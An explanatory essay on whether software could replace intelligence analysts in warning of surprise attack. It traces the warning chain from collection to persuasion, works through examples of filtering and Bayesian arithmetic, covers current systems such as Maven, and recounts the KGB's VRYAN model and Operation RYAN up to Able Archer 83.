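# Can algorithms replace intelligence analysts in warning of surprise attack?

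## What strategic warning is and what a warning analyst does

Strategic warning is notice given to a government, days to years ahead, that an adversary may attack or that the danger from it has changed. Intelligence analysts produce it by reading reports from many sources, comparing them with what they know of a foreign country's army and rulers, and telling their government what they think is coming. Software now does much of the collecting and sorting before this judgement, and some programs forecast conflict directly. Prediction is only part of the analysts' work, so whether software could replace them also depends on the rest of what they do.

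Warning analysts try to prevent strategic surprise, which is an attack or other major hostile move that a state's leaders did not expect in time to prepare for it. An attack that the intelligence service foresaw can still be a strategic surprise if the leaders did not expect it. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) hold that a surprise is strategic only if it catches a decision-maker responsible for policy on the matter and calls for a major response. They add that leaders can be surprised even after a warning, because it may have come too early, the event may have seemed improbable, or they may have had more pressing business.

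Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, distinguished strategic from tactical warning by timing in the 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*. Tactical warning, Grabo wrote, is notice that an attack has begun or is so close that nobody can call the forces back. It serves commanders in the field and leaves almost no time to move troops. Strategic warning comes early enough for military or diplomatic countermeasures. Grabo thought a national service that stays silent until the last minute has failed. Without strategic warning, nobody alerts intelligence collectors to look harder, and commanders may ignore or misread the tactical warning when it arrives.

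*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) places operational warning between the two, for the stage when military preparations are visible but still ambiguous. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 went through all three stages. American and British services warned their governments three months ahead. Russian forces then moved towards the border in large numbers, and on 19 February, days before the first bombardment, they set up field hospitals near it. The French and German governments heard the American warnings but did not believe them. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) reports that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland.

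Military planners would like the last of these stages to bring certainty. Copple once watched a group of American officers try to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan. After more than ninety minutes, they disagreed more than when they started. Copple advises writing plans that work on ambiguous warning, since that is what a government is likely to get.

### The warning chain

Warning became a separate speciality in the late 1940s, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin prompted American analysts to list the activities that might precede an attack. Such an activity is called an indicator, an observable event, such as a call-up of reserves, that is more likely if an attack is being prepared. After the North Korean invasion of June 1950, which surprised Washington, an interagency Watch Committee met at least weekly for 25 years. Grabo was its senior researcher and writer.

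An indicator list covers only part of the work. Copple takes from the defence scholar Thomas Mahnken a chain of four parts. An enemy acts, and the other side's intelligence service either collects evidence of the act or misses it. Analysts interpret the evidence, rightly or wrongly. Decision-makers receive the interpretation and choose whether to act. If they do act, they may choose well or badly. For asking what a machine could do, the analysts' part needs a finer division, because it contains several different jobs. The warning chain used from here on has five steps:

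1. Collection: gathering evidence from satellites, intercepted signals, human sources and published material.
2. Processing: turning that evidence into something usable by translating, counting, identifying and sorting it.
3. Assessment of likelihood: judging how probable an attack is, given the evidence.
4. The decision to warn: choosing whether to alert the leadership now or to wait.
5. Persuasion: getting those who can act to understand and believe the warning.

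The chain does not include Mahnken's last part, which is what leaders do next. The decision to warn is a separate step from the estimate because two analysts who agree on the probability can still disagree about whether to warn. Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes an analyst who has seen some signals in a fast-changing situation and must either alert a principal at once or wait for more information.

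### An exercise on the border

Suppose a country disputes a strip of land with its larger neighbour to the north. In September the neighbour sends four divisions to the frontier and announces its annual exercise.

During collection, satellites photograph the tents and vehicles, a listening post picks up heavier radio traffic, and a military attaché finds a road closed. Collection is weighted towards what the service already thought worth watching. Clerks and software then process this material by counting the vehicles, translating the intercepts and comparing this year's camp with last year's. They also have to catch what Grabo called false confirmation, in which several apparently independent reports come from one origin. A specialist on the neighbour's railways, whom nobody has consulted for years, notices that the army has requisitioned civilian wagons, which it did not do for earlier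 exercises. Grabo thought that such specialists might well be the first to spot something abnormal, because they can recognise the importance of a detail that means nothing to the officer on watch.

In the assessment, the analysts ask the questions that Grabo listed: whether the neighbour is mobilising, whether units have left their home stations, how far the supplies have got, how urgent the activity looks, and whether the army has imposed unusual security. The announcement of an exercise is weak evidence either way. Grabo listed such announcements among the simplest ruses and observed that the same ruses work repeatedly, even on an enemy who knows them. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that Russia used this one before the 2022 invasion.

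Evidence helps if an attack would produce it and an exercise would not. Grabo pointed to Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in, as one way to make analysts weigh each item separately. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one such build-up in twenty has ended in an attack. This is the base rate, the frequency before any new evidence, and it puts the odds of attack at 1 to 19. Then field hospitals stocked with blood appear. If they appear before nine attacks in ten but in only one exercise in ten, they are nine times as likely to be seen if an attack is coming, so the odds rise to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32 per cent. Tanks at the frontier appear in both cases, so seeing them does not change the odds, however alarming they look.

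The figures on military preparations show what the neighbour can do, but not whether it intends to attack. That depends on a political decision, which satellites cannot photograph. The analysts also need to know what their own government has done recently, which the figures leave out. If it held manoeuvres near the frontier in August, the neighbour's build-up may be a defensive response.

At 32 per cent, peace is still more likely than war, but Grabo argued that a high probability is not the only ground for a warning, since some losses are so great that even a small chance of them calls for action. By this reasoning, even a 10 per cent estimate in early December 1941 would probably have led to the dispersal of the fleet at Pearl Harbor. Yet people soon stop listening to a service that always reports the worst case. Waiting a week might bring further evidence, such as news of ammunition trains,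 but it might also use up the week the reserves need to mobilise. The lead time, which is the time between warning and attack, has to be long enough for the planned response.

The timing of an attack is hard to judge. Troops are often in place well before their supplies, so a good intelligence service may warn early, and the attacker may then postpone. Hitler repeatedly put off his offensive in the West during the first months of the Second World War. Warnings that had been correct when issued came to look false, and the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940.

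The last step is to warn the prime minister. Delivering a report is not enough, because the leader, in Grabo's words, "must know that he has been warned", and must trust those giving the warning enough to act. Even then, the prime minister may have good reasons to hesitate, since mobilisation is expensive, frightens the public and could provoke the attack it is meant to deter. If the prime minister mobilises anyway and the four divisions go home in October, nobody on the southern side of the border can tell whether the warning prevented a war or whether there was never going to be one.

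### Signals, noise and the causes of surprise

The requisitioned wagons might have meant war, or they might have meant that the army was short of lorries. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) calls the evidence that points to a coming attack "signals" and the irrelevant or contradictory material around it "noise". Wohlstetter observed that a signal is always clear after the event, because the disaster it pointed to has occurred, but is obscure beforehand and fits several meanings. Hindsight therefore makes past failures look more like negligence than they often were. It can also mislead anyone who tests a warning method, human or automated, on famous attacks, because historians have already picked out the signals.

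More collection does not solve the problem, because it brings in more misleading reports along with more useful ones. Grabo describes a crisis as setting off a flood of reports from foreign governments, newspapers, helpful citizens, cranks and the enemy's disinformation service, many of which analysts cannot confirm or refute in the time they have. Grabo judged that faulty analysis had caused more warning failures than inadequate collection.

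Langan Riekhof and Lin's review of past cases finds four recurring conditions. The attacker may practise denial and deception, hiding real preparations and planting false evidence. Observers may assume that an event cannot happen. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968 in Vietnam, for example, American analysts detected the Communist build-up but did not expect a major offensive during the holiday. Leaders may be busy with other matters. Barriers between organisations may keep fragments of evidence apart, as they did before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

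Fixed assumptions make the other three worse. People readily accept evidence that suits their existing view and hold contrary evidence to a much higher standard. When they lack proof of what a foreign leader intends, they assume he will behave as they would, which Grabo called mirror-imaging. A risky attack then looks irrational and therefore unlikely. The best deceptions reinforce what the victim already believes. Senior officials are at least as vulnerable as their analysts, because they see less of the detail and so rely more on their earlier beliefs. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling added that people don't act until they are sure the situation requires it, and by then it is usually too late.

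Some caution is due because most of this knowledge comes from studies of disasters. Ikani points out that successful warnings are less visible and often stay secret. The same assumptions and overworked leaders may have been present in many cases where a warning succeeded.

### When the whole picture is wrong

In the border case, the service knew its neighbour and was unsure only whether and when it would attack. A fundamental surprise shows that a state's whole picture of its adversary was wrong, not just its estimate of time or place. In *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, Bar (2025) calls a surprise fundamental only if nobody had considered the scenario possible at all. If the service knew of the threat but thought it improbable in the circumstances, the surprise was "situational". Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, classes the atomic bomb, as Japan's leaders experienced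 it, and the fall of the Shah of Iran as fundamental. He classes the 1973 attack on Israel as situational and the 2023 attack as situational "in the guise of" fundamental.

That last label is awkward, which suggests that the test is too strict for some cases. A service may have a scenario on file and still find it unthinkable because of what it believes about the enemy. But Bar's test does identify a practical difference in how quickly a service can recover. It can recover quickly from a situational surprise because its linguists, sources and sensors are already in place. After a fundamental surprise, it has to acquire them, which takes far more time than it has during the war.

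Fundamental surprise also exposes a weakness in indicator lists. A service collects intelligence on the threats it already knows, the results confirm its view of the threats, and the next list looks much like the last. Bar suggests using AI to flag trends well outside a service's stated requirements, so that someone at least looks at them, but he reports no trial of this idea.

### What counts as a successful warning

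The prime minister who mobilised and then watched the divisions go home would find it hard to judge the analysts' warning. It was wrong if judged by what happened. Ikani, quoting an earlier study, notes the paradox that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because they give leaders time to avert the threat. Ikani also counts the American warnings about Ukraine as a success, although the invasion went ahead.

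Ikani therefore grades a warning on three dimensions. The analytical dimension concerns whether the service understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension concerns whether the warning travelled through the organisation to people able to act. The political dimension concerns whether those people took it seriously, and a leader who weighs a warning and rejects it on its merits has not failed on this count. Each dimension has five grades, from full success to complete failure. Ikani applied them to three cases:

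| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU warning before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |

In the American case, the agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the computers of the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the Democratic Party. An FBI agent phoned to warn the committee, but the switchboard put him through to the general help desk. The committee took nine months to cooperate fully. In the European case, the warning failed at a later stage. The EU's delegation in Moscow warned in October 2013 that Russia might use Crimea to retaliate against Ukraine, and its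 consulate in Sevastopol reported troop movements. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers raised the warning at the EU's highest foreign-policy forum, where colleagues dismissed them as "Russia hawks".

These grades are one scholar's judgements in hindsight, and another scholar might grade a case higher or lower. The separation still holds. The analysis at the help desk was already right, so a perfect forecast would have changed nothing there.

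### Three meanings of "replace"

Whether algorithms can replace analysts is therefore several separate questions, and evidence on one may be of little use in answering the others.

One question is whether a machine can do each step of the chain as well as a person. Researchers can test the steps separately, for instance by counting the vehicles a program misses in photographs or comparing its forecasts with what happened, though persuasion is much harder to score.

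Another question is whether a machine can run the whole chain, from sensor to leader, unattended. Doing well on each step separately does not show that it can. If each of five steps goes right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, all five go right only 59 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to people, but an analyst who doubts a count of railway wagons can ask for another photograph. An unattended system would need some equivalent, or a miscount at the second step would reach the prime minister uncorrected.

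The remaining question is whether a machine should have the authority to warn. The answer depends partly on the machine's accuracy, but also on who would be accountable if a mobilisation proved needless or provoked a neighbouring state, and on whether a leader would act on a program's warning. A government could let software do nearly all the analysis and still require an officer to sign the warning. It could also let a crude program that only counts railway wagons alert the prime minister directly.

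## How machines collect and sort intelligence before an analyst sees it

Intelligence services collect far more than their staff can look at. The US Air Force recorded some 37 years of video in 2011, according to figures that Keith Dear, then a wing commander in Royal Air Force intelligence, quoted in *A Very British AI Revolution in Intelligence is Needed* (War on the Rocks, 2018). Much of that footage went unanalysed, and about 60 per cent of it contained nothing of value. Services therefore use software to find things in raw recordings, link them to other records, pick out what deserves attention and draft a summary. By the time an analyst reads anything, programs have made many small decisions about what the evidence is and whether it matters.

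The civilian railway wagons that the neighbour's army requisitioned in the border example show where those decisions can go wrong.

### From a sensor reading to a labelled object

The evidence begins when a satellite photographs a rail yard and a listening post records a railway dispatcher's calls. This produces an image file and a sound file, each with a time and place attached. The usual error is a gap in the record. The wagons may move at night or under cloud, or the satellite may be photographing somewhere else, and no later program can recover what the sensor missed. A sensor can also record something false. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make fabrication much easier and so raise the value of human sources, because case officers can test a source's reliability over time and use the source to corroborate technical collection.

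An object-detection program labels objects in the image. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a model that classifies a picture as containing a jeep, a truck, a tank or none of the vehicles on its list. Such models usually produce a score, and the system acts when the score crosses a threshold. A shape in the yard that scores 0.7 for "wagon" is counted if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8. Lowering the threshold finds more of the wagons but also counts more sheds as wagons by mistake.

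The program also cannot report a type of object that its designers left off the list. It may label a new bridging vehicle a truck, or not report it at all. Even well-funded users have trouble keeping the list up to date. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, wrote that with existing tools for tracking space and missile threats, it is hard to keep threat models current and to tell closely spaced objects apart, as Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*.

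The photograph shows wagons but not who controls them. That information is in the dispatcher's call, which a second program transcribes and then translates. Intelligence Community News' *From Hours to Minutes*, an industry article, describes tools that also identify speakers and recognise sounds such as gunfire or the cocking of a weapon, and says that governments already use them. A transcription program may get the name of a station wrong, and a translation program may render "requisitioned" as "requested". Such errors are hard to notice because, as Grossman and Goldman point out, a language model's mistakes keep the nuance and grammatical flow of ordinary language. An analyst who does not know the original language has no reason to question the wrong word.

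### Matching people and units across sources

The service now holds labelled objects and translated text from many sources. A matching program compares the names, places, dates and telephone numbers in them and links the records that seem to concern the same person or unit. This produces a single file on, say, the neighbour's railway battalion.

People do this work slowly. In Basra in 2005, Dear came across reports of two insurgents with the same name in different parts of the city and took weeks to realise that they were different men. Dear thought AI could have separated them quickly. But it could also make the same mistake with thousands of names at once. A program that merges two battalions into one makes a build-up look half its real size, and one that splits a battalion into two makes it look twice as large.

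Bad matching also produces the false confirmation that Grabo warned of. In the border example, field hospitals stocked with blood multiplied the odds of attack by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19. Suppose a single report of those hospitals reaches the service three times, through an ally, a newspaper and an embassy. If the program fails to link the three versions, a formula that treats each as new evidence will multiply the odds by nine three times, giving 729:19, or a probability of 97 per cent. The correct probability is still about 32 per cent.

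### Ranking a million items

Next, a program scores each record by how closely it resembles material that mattered in the past or how far it departs from the normal pattern. Analysts see the highest-scoring records as a ranked list or as alerts. An anomaly detector might flag a base where radio traffic is double its usual September level. But if a neighbouring country holds military exercises at the frontier every September, the detector's baseline for that month already includes an army there, so it may not flag a similar buildup before an attack.

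Even a good filter gives analysts mostly irrelevant items, because so few of the incoming items matter. Suppose that 1,000,000 items arrive in a week and 200 of them bear on whether the neighbour will attack. A filter that passes 10,000 items, including 190 of the 200, finds 95 per cent of the relevant items and cuts the reading by 99 per cent. Yet only 1.9 per cent of the items it passes are relevant. It wrongly passes fewer than one in a hundred of the irrelevant items, but there are 999,800 of them, so 9,810 get through. At two minutes an item, reading everything the filter passes would occupy about eight analysts for a 40-hour week. For half of those items to be relevant, the filter would have to pass about one-fiftieth as many irrelevant items while still finding the same 190 relevant ones.

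The filter discards the other ten relevant items. Analysts notice the irrelevant reports it lets through, since they have to read them, but they never learn about the relevant ones it discarded unless the service checks. Losing ten items out of 200 may be harmless if the other 190 point to the same conclusion, but it is serious if one of the ten is the only report of ammunition trains. The losses are also unlikely to be random. A filter trained on past crises will tend to discard evidence unlike anything in them, such as reports of civilian wagons, which no earlier exercise on this border had involved.

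Loosening the filter helps only up to a point. If it passed 50,000 items and caught 198 of the 200 relevant ones, only 0.4 per cent of the items passed would be relevant. A better remedy is to have a current language model compare each of the first 10,000 items with the actual question. If the model kept 400 of them, including 180 relevant ones, 45 per cent of what analysts received would be relevant, but the number of relevant items lost would double from ten to twenty.

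A service could instead run the language model on the whole million to avoid losing what the first filter wrongly discards, but that would take a hundred times as much computing. Computing power is scarce on secret networks. In September 2026, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called it one of the department's biggest challenges (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He said the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data.

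### Drafting the summary

The last stage turns the surviving items into a written report. *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that drafts situation reports from the news. The system groups two weeks of news summaries into major events, writes a heading for each and uses the heading to find more articles. It then generates questions an analyst might ask, such as whether Russia is positioning forces for further action in Ukraine. Finally, it extracts claims that bear on each question and writes a summary with links to the sources.

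Their reviewers judged that more than 80 per cent of the questions sought strategic information and that more than 90 per cent of the summaries were tactically useful. An expert analyst then edited the drafts to an acceptable standard, removing less than 2.5 per cent of the text. Most of the edits added evidence, so the drafts were mostly accurate but thinly supported. The test revealed errors more clearly than omissions, because an editor may not know that an article is missing.

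Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant on a handbook and a mission report, and it summarised both well. But when they repeated a conversation about military uses on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. Both studies used models from the GPT-4 period, so their error rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The newer models' general ability doesn't settle how well they handle this material. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a test of 5,525 questions on 415 geopolitical and strategic reports, begins by noting that it "remains unclear" how reliably current models can answer such questions.

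A summary can also mislead without containing an error. "The exercise resembles those of earlier years, with some disruption to rail traffic" would be a fair summary of the border evidence, but it would omit the requisitioned wagons.

### What armed forces use in 2026

The best-known system that combines several of these stages is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. It brings together data streams and intelligence from separate systems for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. According to Harper, it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a programme of record, an established programme rather than an experiment, by the end of the fiscal year. Croxton (2026)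 reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

The same official, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. The figure is evidence of speed, but it doesn't show how many of the targets Maven identified correctly, and it comes from a war that had already begun. In targeting, commanders know who the enemy is and want to find its launchers. Before a surprise attack, a warning service may find the launchers easily and still not know whether anyone intends to use them. Targeting software is still of some use for warning, because it can also count the launchers it locates.

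NATO has its own version. In Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith writes that the alliance declared the system fully operational in August 2026, after testing it across Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. About 550 people had used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, where headquarters staff practised following events and making decisions with it. The declaration means the system is ready for use, but it doesn't measure how often the system is right.

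Intelligence agencies fused sources in this way before language models existed. In 2007 the US National Security Agency set up the Real Time Regional Gateway in Iraq in response to roadside bombs. Grossman and Goldman describe how it combined intercepted signals with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground. Because the agency processed the data inside Iraq, soldiers received information within hours or minutes instead of days or weeks.

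The Pentagon now wants software that can warn of missile attacks within seconds. The Defense Innovation Unit's request of September 2026 asks for a system that combines live video, radar, satellite images and classified reports into alerts with a confidence score, no more than five seconds after the data arrive. Peck reports that the alerts are meant to work with an analyst in the process, with a person supervising it, or with full automation. This would be tactical warning, since the missiles may already be in flight, and a call for bids shows only what the Pentagon would like to have. Still, the request allows for alerts to pass from one machine to another without an analyst reading them.

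In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) imagine a state with "CIA analysts in a data-center". They expect models that handle both text and images to combine satellite pictures, phone-location traces, social media records and documents in one system that officials can question. To assess these abilities, they ran a preliminary uplift study, which measures how much AI improves people's performance at a task. They also classified the factual questions such a system could answer and modelled what determines its capability.

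A system of this kind is suited to a question like "How many wagons left the yard last week?", which has a factual answer that someone could check. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from an American think tank, accordingly lists more accurate tracking of conflict indicators among the most promising uses of AI in warning. Good results on such questions would be only indirect evidence of how well a system could answer "Will the neighbour attack in October?", which may have no settled answer yet if the neighbour's rulers have not decided.

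### How much work is left for analysts

People in the profession were arguing about whether computers could replace analysts before language models could do much of this work. In 2017 Mark Gilchrist bet that computers would never offer more certainty than a team of experienced analysts who understood how hard the task was. *The future of intelligence analysis*, a reply published in The Strategist that year, predicted that he would lose the bet. It also objected that neither people nor algorithms could meet the standard of "making sense of war's inherent unpredictability".

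Dear wanted to speed up the change by replacing personnel with algorithms as far as possible, and he called on his colleagues to "collude in the effort to replace ourselves". He argued that people could no longer read even the relevant part of the incoming material, that the cost of employing them left NATO's European armies small beside Russia's, and that rivals would automate anyway. He dismissed much of the resistance as special pleading by professionals who agree that machines will take over every occupation but their own. Under his proposal, a smaller number of deep experts would oversee teams of "intelbots".

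Dear set a target for Britain of automating 60 per cent of intelligence work by 2025, but he was inconsistent about which work that included. At the start of his article, the target covers collection, processing and analysis. Near the end, "current intelligence updates" replace analysis. These are much easier to automate because they report what has happened and can be written without judging what it means. The consultancy estimates he relied on concerned data collection and processing, so they gave little support to the idea that software could take over the harder parts of analysis.

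A 2015 article in the CIA's journal made a narrower case for automation. It proposed that software write the routine reports on measurable events, such as missile tests and movements of forces, much as news agencies already used it to report company earnings. That would give analysts time for countries that intelligence services usually neglect. Reporting on foreign governments' intentions would be much harder to automate, according to the article, because the evidence is fragmentary and mostly impossible to measure. This division of labour fits the pipeline better than Dear's does, because the program that counts wagons can report the count while an analyst works out why the army wants them.

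Pili (2021), in *Why HAL 9000 Is Not the Future of Intelligence Analysis*, replies that people must stay at the centre. He argues that machines only extract what their data already contain, so they cannot synthesise information as a person does or add to what is known, and that they cannot adapt when conditions change. He adds that calculations based on past frequencies cannot predict the choices of an adversary who has free will. The results must also be checked, and if a machine checks them, another machine must check that one, and so on without end. He concludes that people must either trust the results blindly or check them themselves. His example of human checking is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's report of five incoming American missiles to be a malfunction.

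The first of these arguments was weak even when Pili made it. An intelligence service may hold the data that support a conclusion without having drawn it, for example when the report on wagons is in one file and the report on blood supplies is in another. If Grabo was right to blame analysis more than collection for past failures, finding such links would be very valuable. Current models can also do more than Pili allowed. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes a test in which language models analyzed the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict using only the information available at each moment. Their analyses often went beyond public statements to military posture, deterrence and material limits. A language model can also use a new report without retraining, whereas the chess program Pili gave as an example of a slow learner needed thousands of games to correct one mistake.

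The argument from free will favours neither analysts nor algorithms, because neither can read the minds of a neighbouring state's rulers. If those rulers might still change their plans, a person or a program can offer only a probability of attack.

Pili's point about checking needs qualifying. Human analysts also check one another, and nobody concludes that this requires an endless line of them. A second check is useful if it fails on different items from the first. In the filter example, a second filter that also found 95 per cent of relevant items, but made independent errors, would recover nine or ten of the ten that the first one missed. A filter built from the same past crises might recover none. A railway specialist is a valuable checker because she knows something that is not in the filter's data, and another machine built from different data could be valuable for the same reason.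 Pili's own example of bad data supports this. If a database lists Bach's music under Beethoven's name, every program that relies on it will repeat the mistake, and so will a student who has learned only from that database.

Dear's forecast has held up well on processing but less well on replacement. Programs now detect, translate, match and draft at a scale no human staff could match. But Grossman and Goldman observe that an AI model rarely replaces a person and more often automates or assists with particular tasks. Maven's growth in 2026 measures how many people use it, not how many analysts their services could do without. It is consistent with either a smaller analytical staff in future or the same staff covering more of the world.

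The remaining disagreement is mainly about ambiguous evidence. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another article in the CIA's journal, argues that any question worth an analyst's time involves incomplete and contradictory information, and doubts that generative AI suits such questions. The Middle East test partly supports this view, since the models were more reliable on economic and logistical matters than on ambiguous politics with many actors. But this is a difference of degree, and political analysts also have a long record of being surprised by ambiguous politics.

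Smith expects judgement to become more valuable as machines make analysis plentiful, but he leaves open whether machines might eventually exercise judgement too. An intelligence service exercises some of that judgement before any evidence arrives, when it tells a filter what counts as relevant. This is similar to deciding who is an enemy, and Pili notes that "enemy" is a political category, which no sensor can detect. A language model could suggest adding railways to the filter's list, but the service would still have to decide how much satellite time to give them and which other country to watch less closely.

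## Computers that score warning signs, from the KGB to Afghanistan

After filtering, an intelligence service still has hundreds of relevant items and has to judge what they mean together. An indicator model is the simplest way to automate that judgement. Its designers list events they expect to precede an attack and assign each one points. The program adds up the points for the events that have occurred and raises an alarm when the total passes a set score.

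### How an indicator model works

In the border example, stocked field hospitals were nine times as likely to appear before an attack as during an exercise, while tanks at the frontier were equally likely in both cases. Suppose requisitioned railway wagons are four times as likely before an attack, and cancelled leave twice as likely. If all four signs appear and are independent of one another, they multiply the odds of attack by 9 × 4 × 2 × 1, or 72.

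A program can add instead of multiplying if each weight is the logarithm of its ratio. With logarithms to base 2, the hospitals score 3.2 points, the wagons 2, the cancelled leave 1 and the tanks 0. If the service sets the alarm at 5 points, hospitals and wagons together set it off, but wagons and cancelled leave do not. A fuller version would also subtract points when an expected sign is missing.

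Adding up the scores is easy, but finding the right weights is harder, because each weight depends on how often a sign appeared before attacks and how often it appeared at other times. A service that has never seen an attack has to guess how often a sign would appear before one. Signs may also share a cause. One order from the army's chief surgeon could produce field hospitals, an appeal for blood donors and cancelled leave for doctors, and a model that scores these separately counts a single order three times. The total also depends on honest reporting. If the people who fill in the forms know which answer headquarters wants, they may supply it whether or not a war is coming.

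### The KGB's measure of Soviet weakness

The KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service, developed a computer model called VRYAN in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. The name came from the Russian words for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The most detailed account is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the White House. The US government partly declassified the review in 2015 but still withholds many of its sources, and the Board qualified many of the details with "reportedly".

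VRYAN compared the overall power of the two countries rather than looking for preparations for an attack. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from economists and military experts elsewhere in the government. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

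The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The specialists considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, but preferred 70. If the figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results every month. By 1984 the figure was 45.

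The system rested on the premise that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger. The staff could not test that premise, however much data they entered, because nobody had ever launched a nuclear first strike on a nuclear-armed rival. The limited historical evidence was against it, since the United States had been the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union. Because of the system's design, a bad year for the Soviet economy could also move it closer to raising an alarm, even if American plans had not changed.

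A false alarm could have been very dangerous. According to a passage in the Board's review, its source blacked out, the Soviet Union would strike first within weeks of the figure falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the model was part of any war plan, and judged its influence on the Politburo "not clear". It suspected the numbers appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

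### Orders to look for signs of war

In 1981 the KGB also began asking its officers abroad for direct evidence of an attack, an effort historians usually call Operation RYAN. Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, told a conference that May that foreign intelligence must "not miss the real risk" of war, in a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington. Andropov set up a special institute to run the operation and, despite pleas for more time, gave its staff until November to have the first requirements ready. Some officers in the field blamed the deadline for badly designed questions.

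In February 1983 Moscow sent KGB stations in NATO countries a standing order. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published it. The order gave officers seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, such as finding out where ministers would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Moscow estimated that seven to ten days would pass between a NATO decision to attack and the attack. Stations had to report every two weeks, and for the first time the KGB required them to report even when they had found nothing new.

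The list of indicators kept growing, and a KGB catalogue examined in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, has 292. Some of them concern the White House car park. The catalogue comes from the files of the Stasi, the East German security service, which helped the KGB with the project. Nate Jones found the full catalogue more sensible than earlier accounts had suggested. Its compilers knew, for example, about the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war.

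Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and another of the three, was less impressed. For some indicators, the compilers assumed that NATO would prepare for war as the Warsaw Pact would, by stockpiling oil and slaughtering large numbers of cattle. Fischer thought they might have been drawing on the German invasion of 1941, when an attacker needed months to mobilise. A third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert in the 1980s, so they could have attacked without most of those preparations.

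Fischer also found no sign that either service had weighted or ranked the indicators, or set a total score that would mean war. The VRYAN model had weights and a threshold, but it measured the balance of power, not the preparations for war listed in the catalogue. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree, which showed how much its agents could watch but did not measure the chance of an attack.

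The reporting system had a worse fault, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described as a self-reinforcing cycle. None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed an attack was near, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but the officers still sent what Moscow wanted. When a local campaign for blood donors appeared in the news, they reported it because blood drives were on the list. Headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the station took a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance".

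Such reports were almost worthless as evidence. An officer who reports every blood drive will send the same report in peacetime as before a war, so an indicator model should give it almost no weight. Because KGB stations did not normally name their sources, an analyst in Moscow could also mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence. The leaders' fear of an attack led to more reports, which then seemed to justify it.

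Some senior officers saw the risk. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy director of KGB foreign intelligence, raised with the Stasi "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, wanted constant checks on whether a development amounted to a crisis, and doubted that the Soviet plans for computers would ever work. The monthly reports still continued until April 1989, after years of improving relations with the United States.

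### How dangerous was 1983?

The best-known test of the system came from 7 to 11 November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The KGB had already told its stations that a real attack might begin under cover of an exercise. On 8 or 9 November, it asked its stations in Western Europe to report on a supposed alert at American bases.

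The Board found that the Warsaw Pact had reacted on an unparalleled scale. Its aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Soviet helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Commanders suspended almost all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The Board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried but that the depth of their worry was "difficult to gauge". American intelligence had seen no sign of the much larger mobilisation it expected before an attack on NATO.

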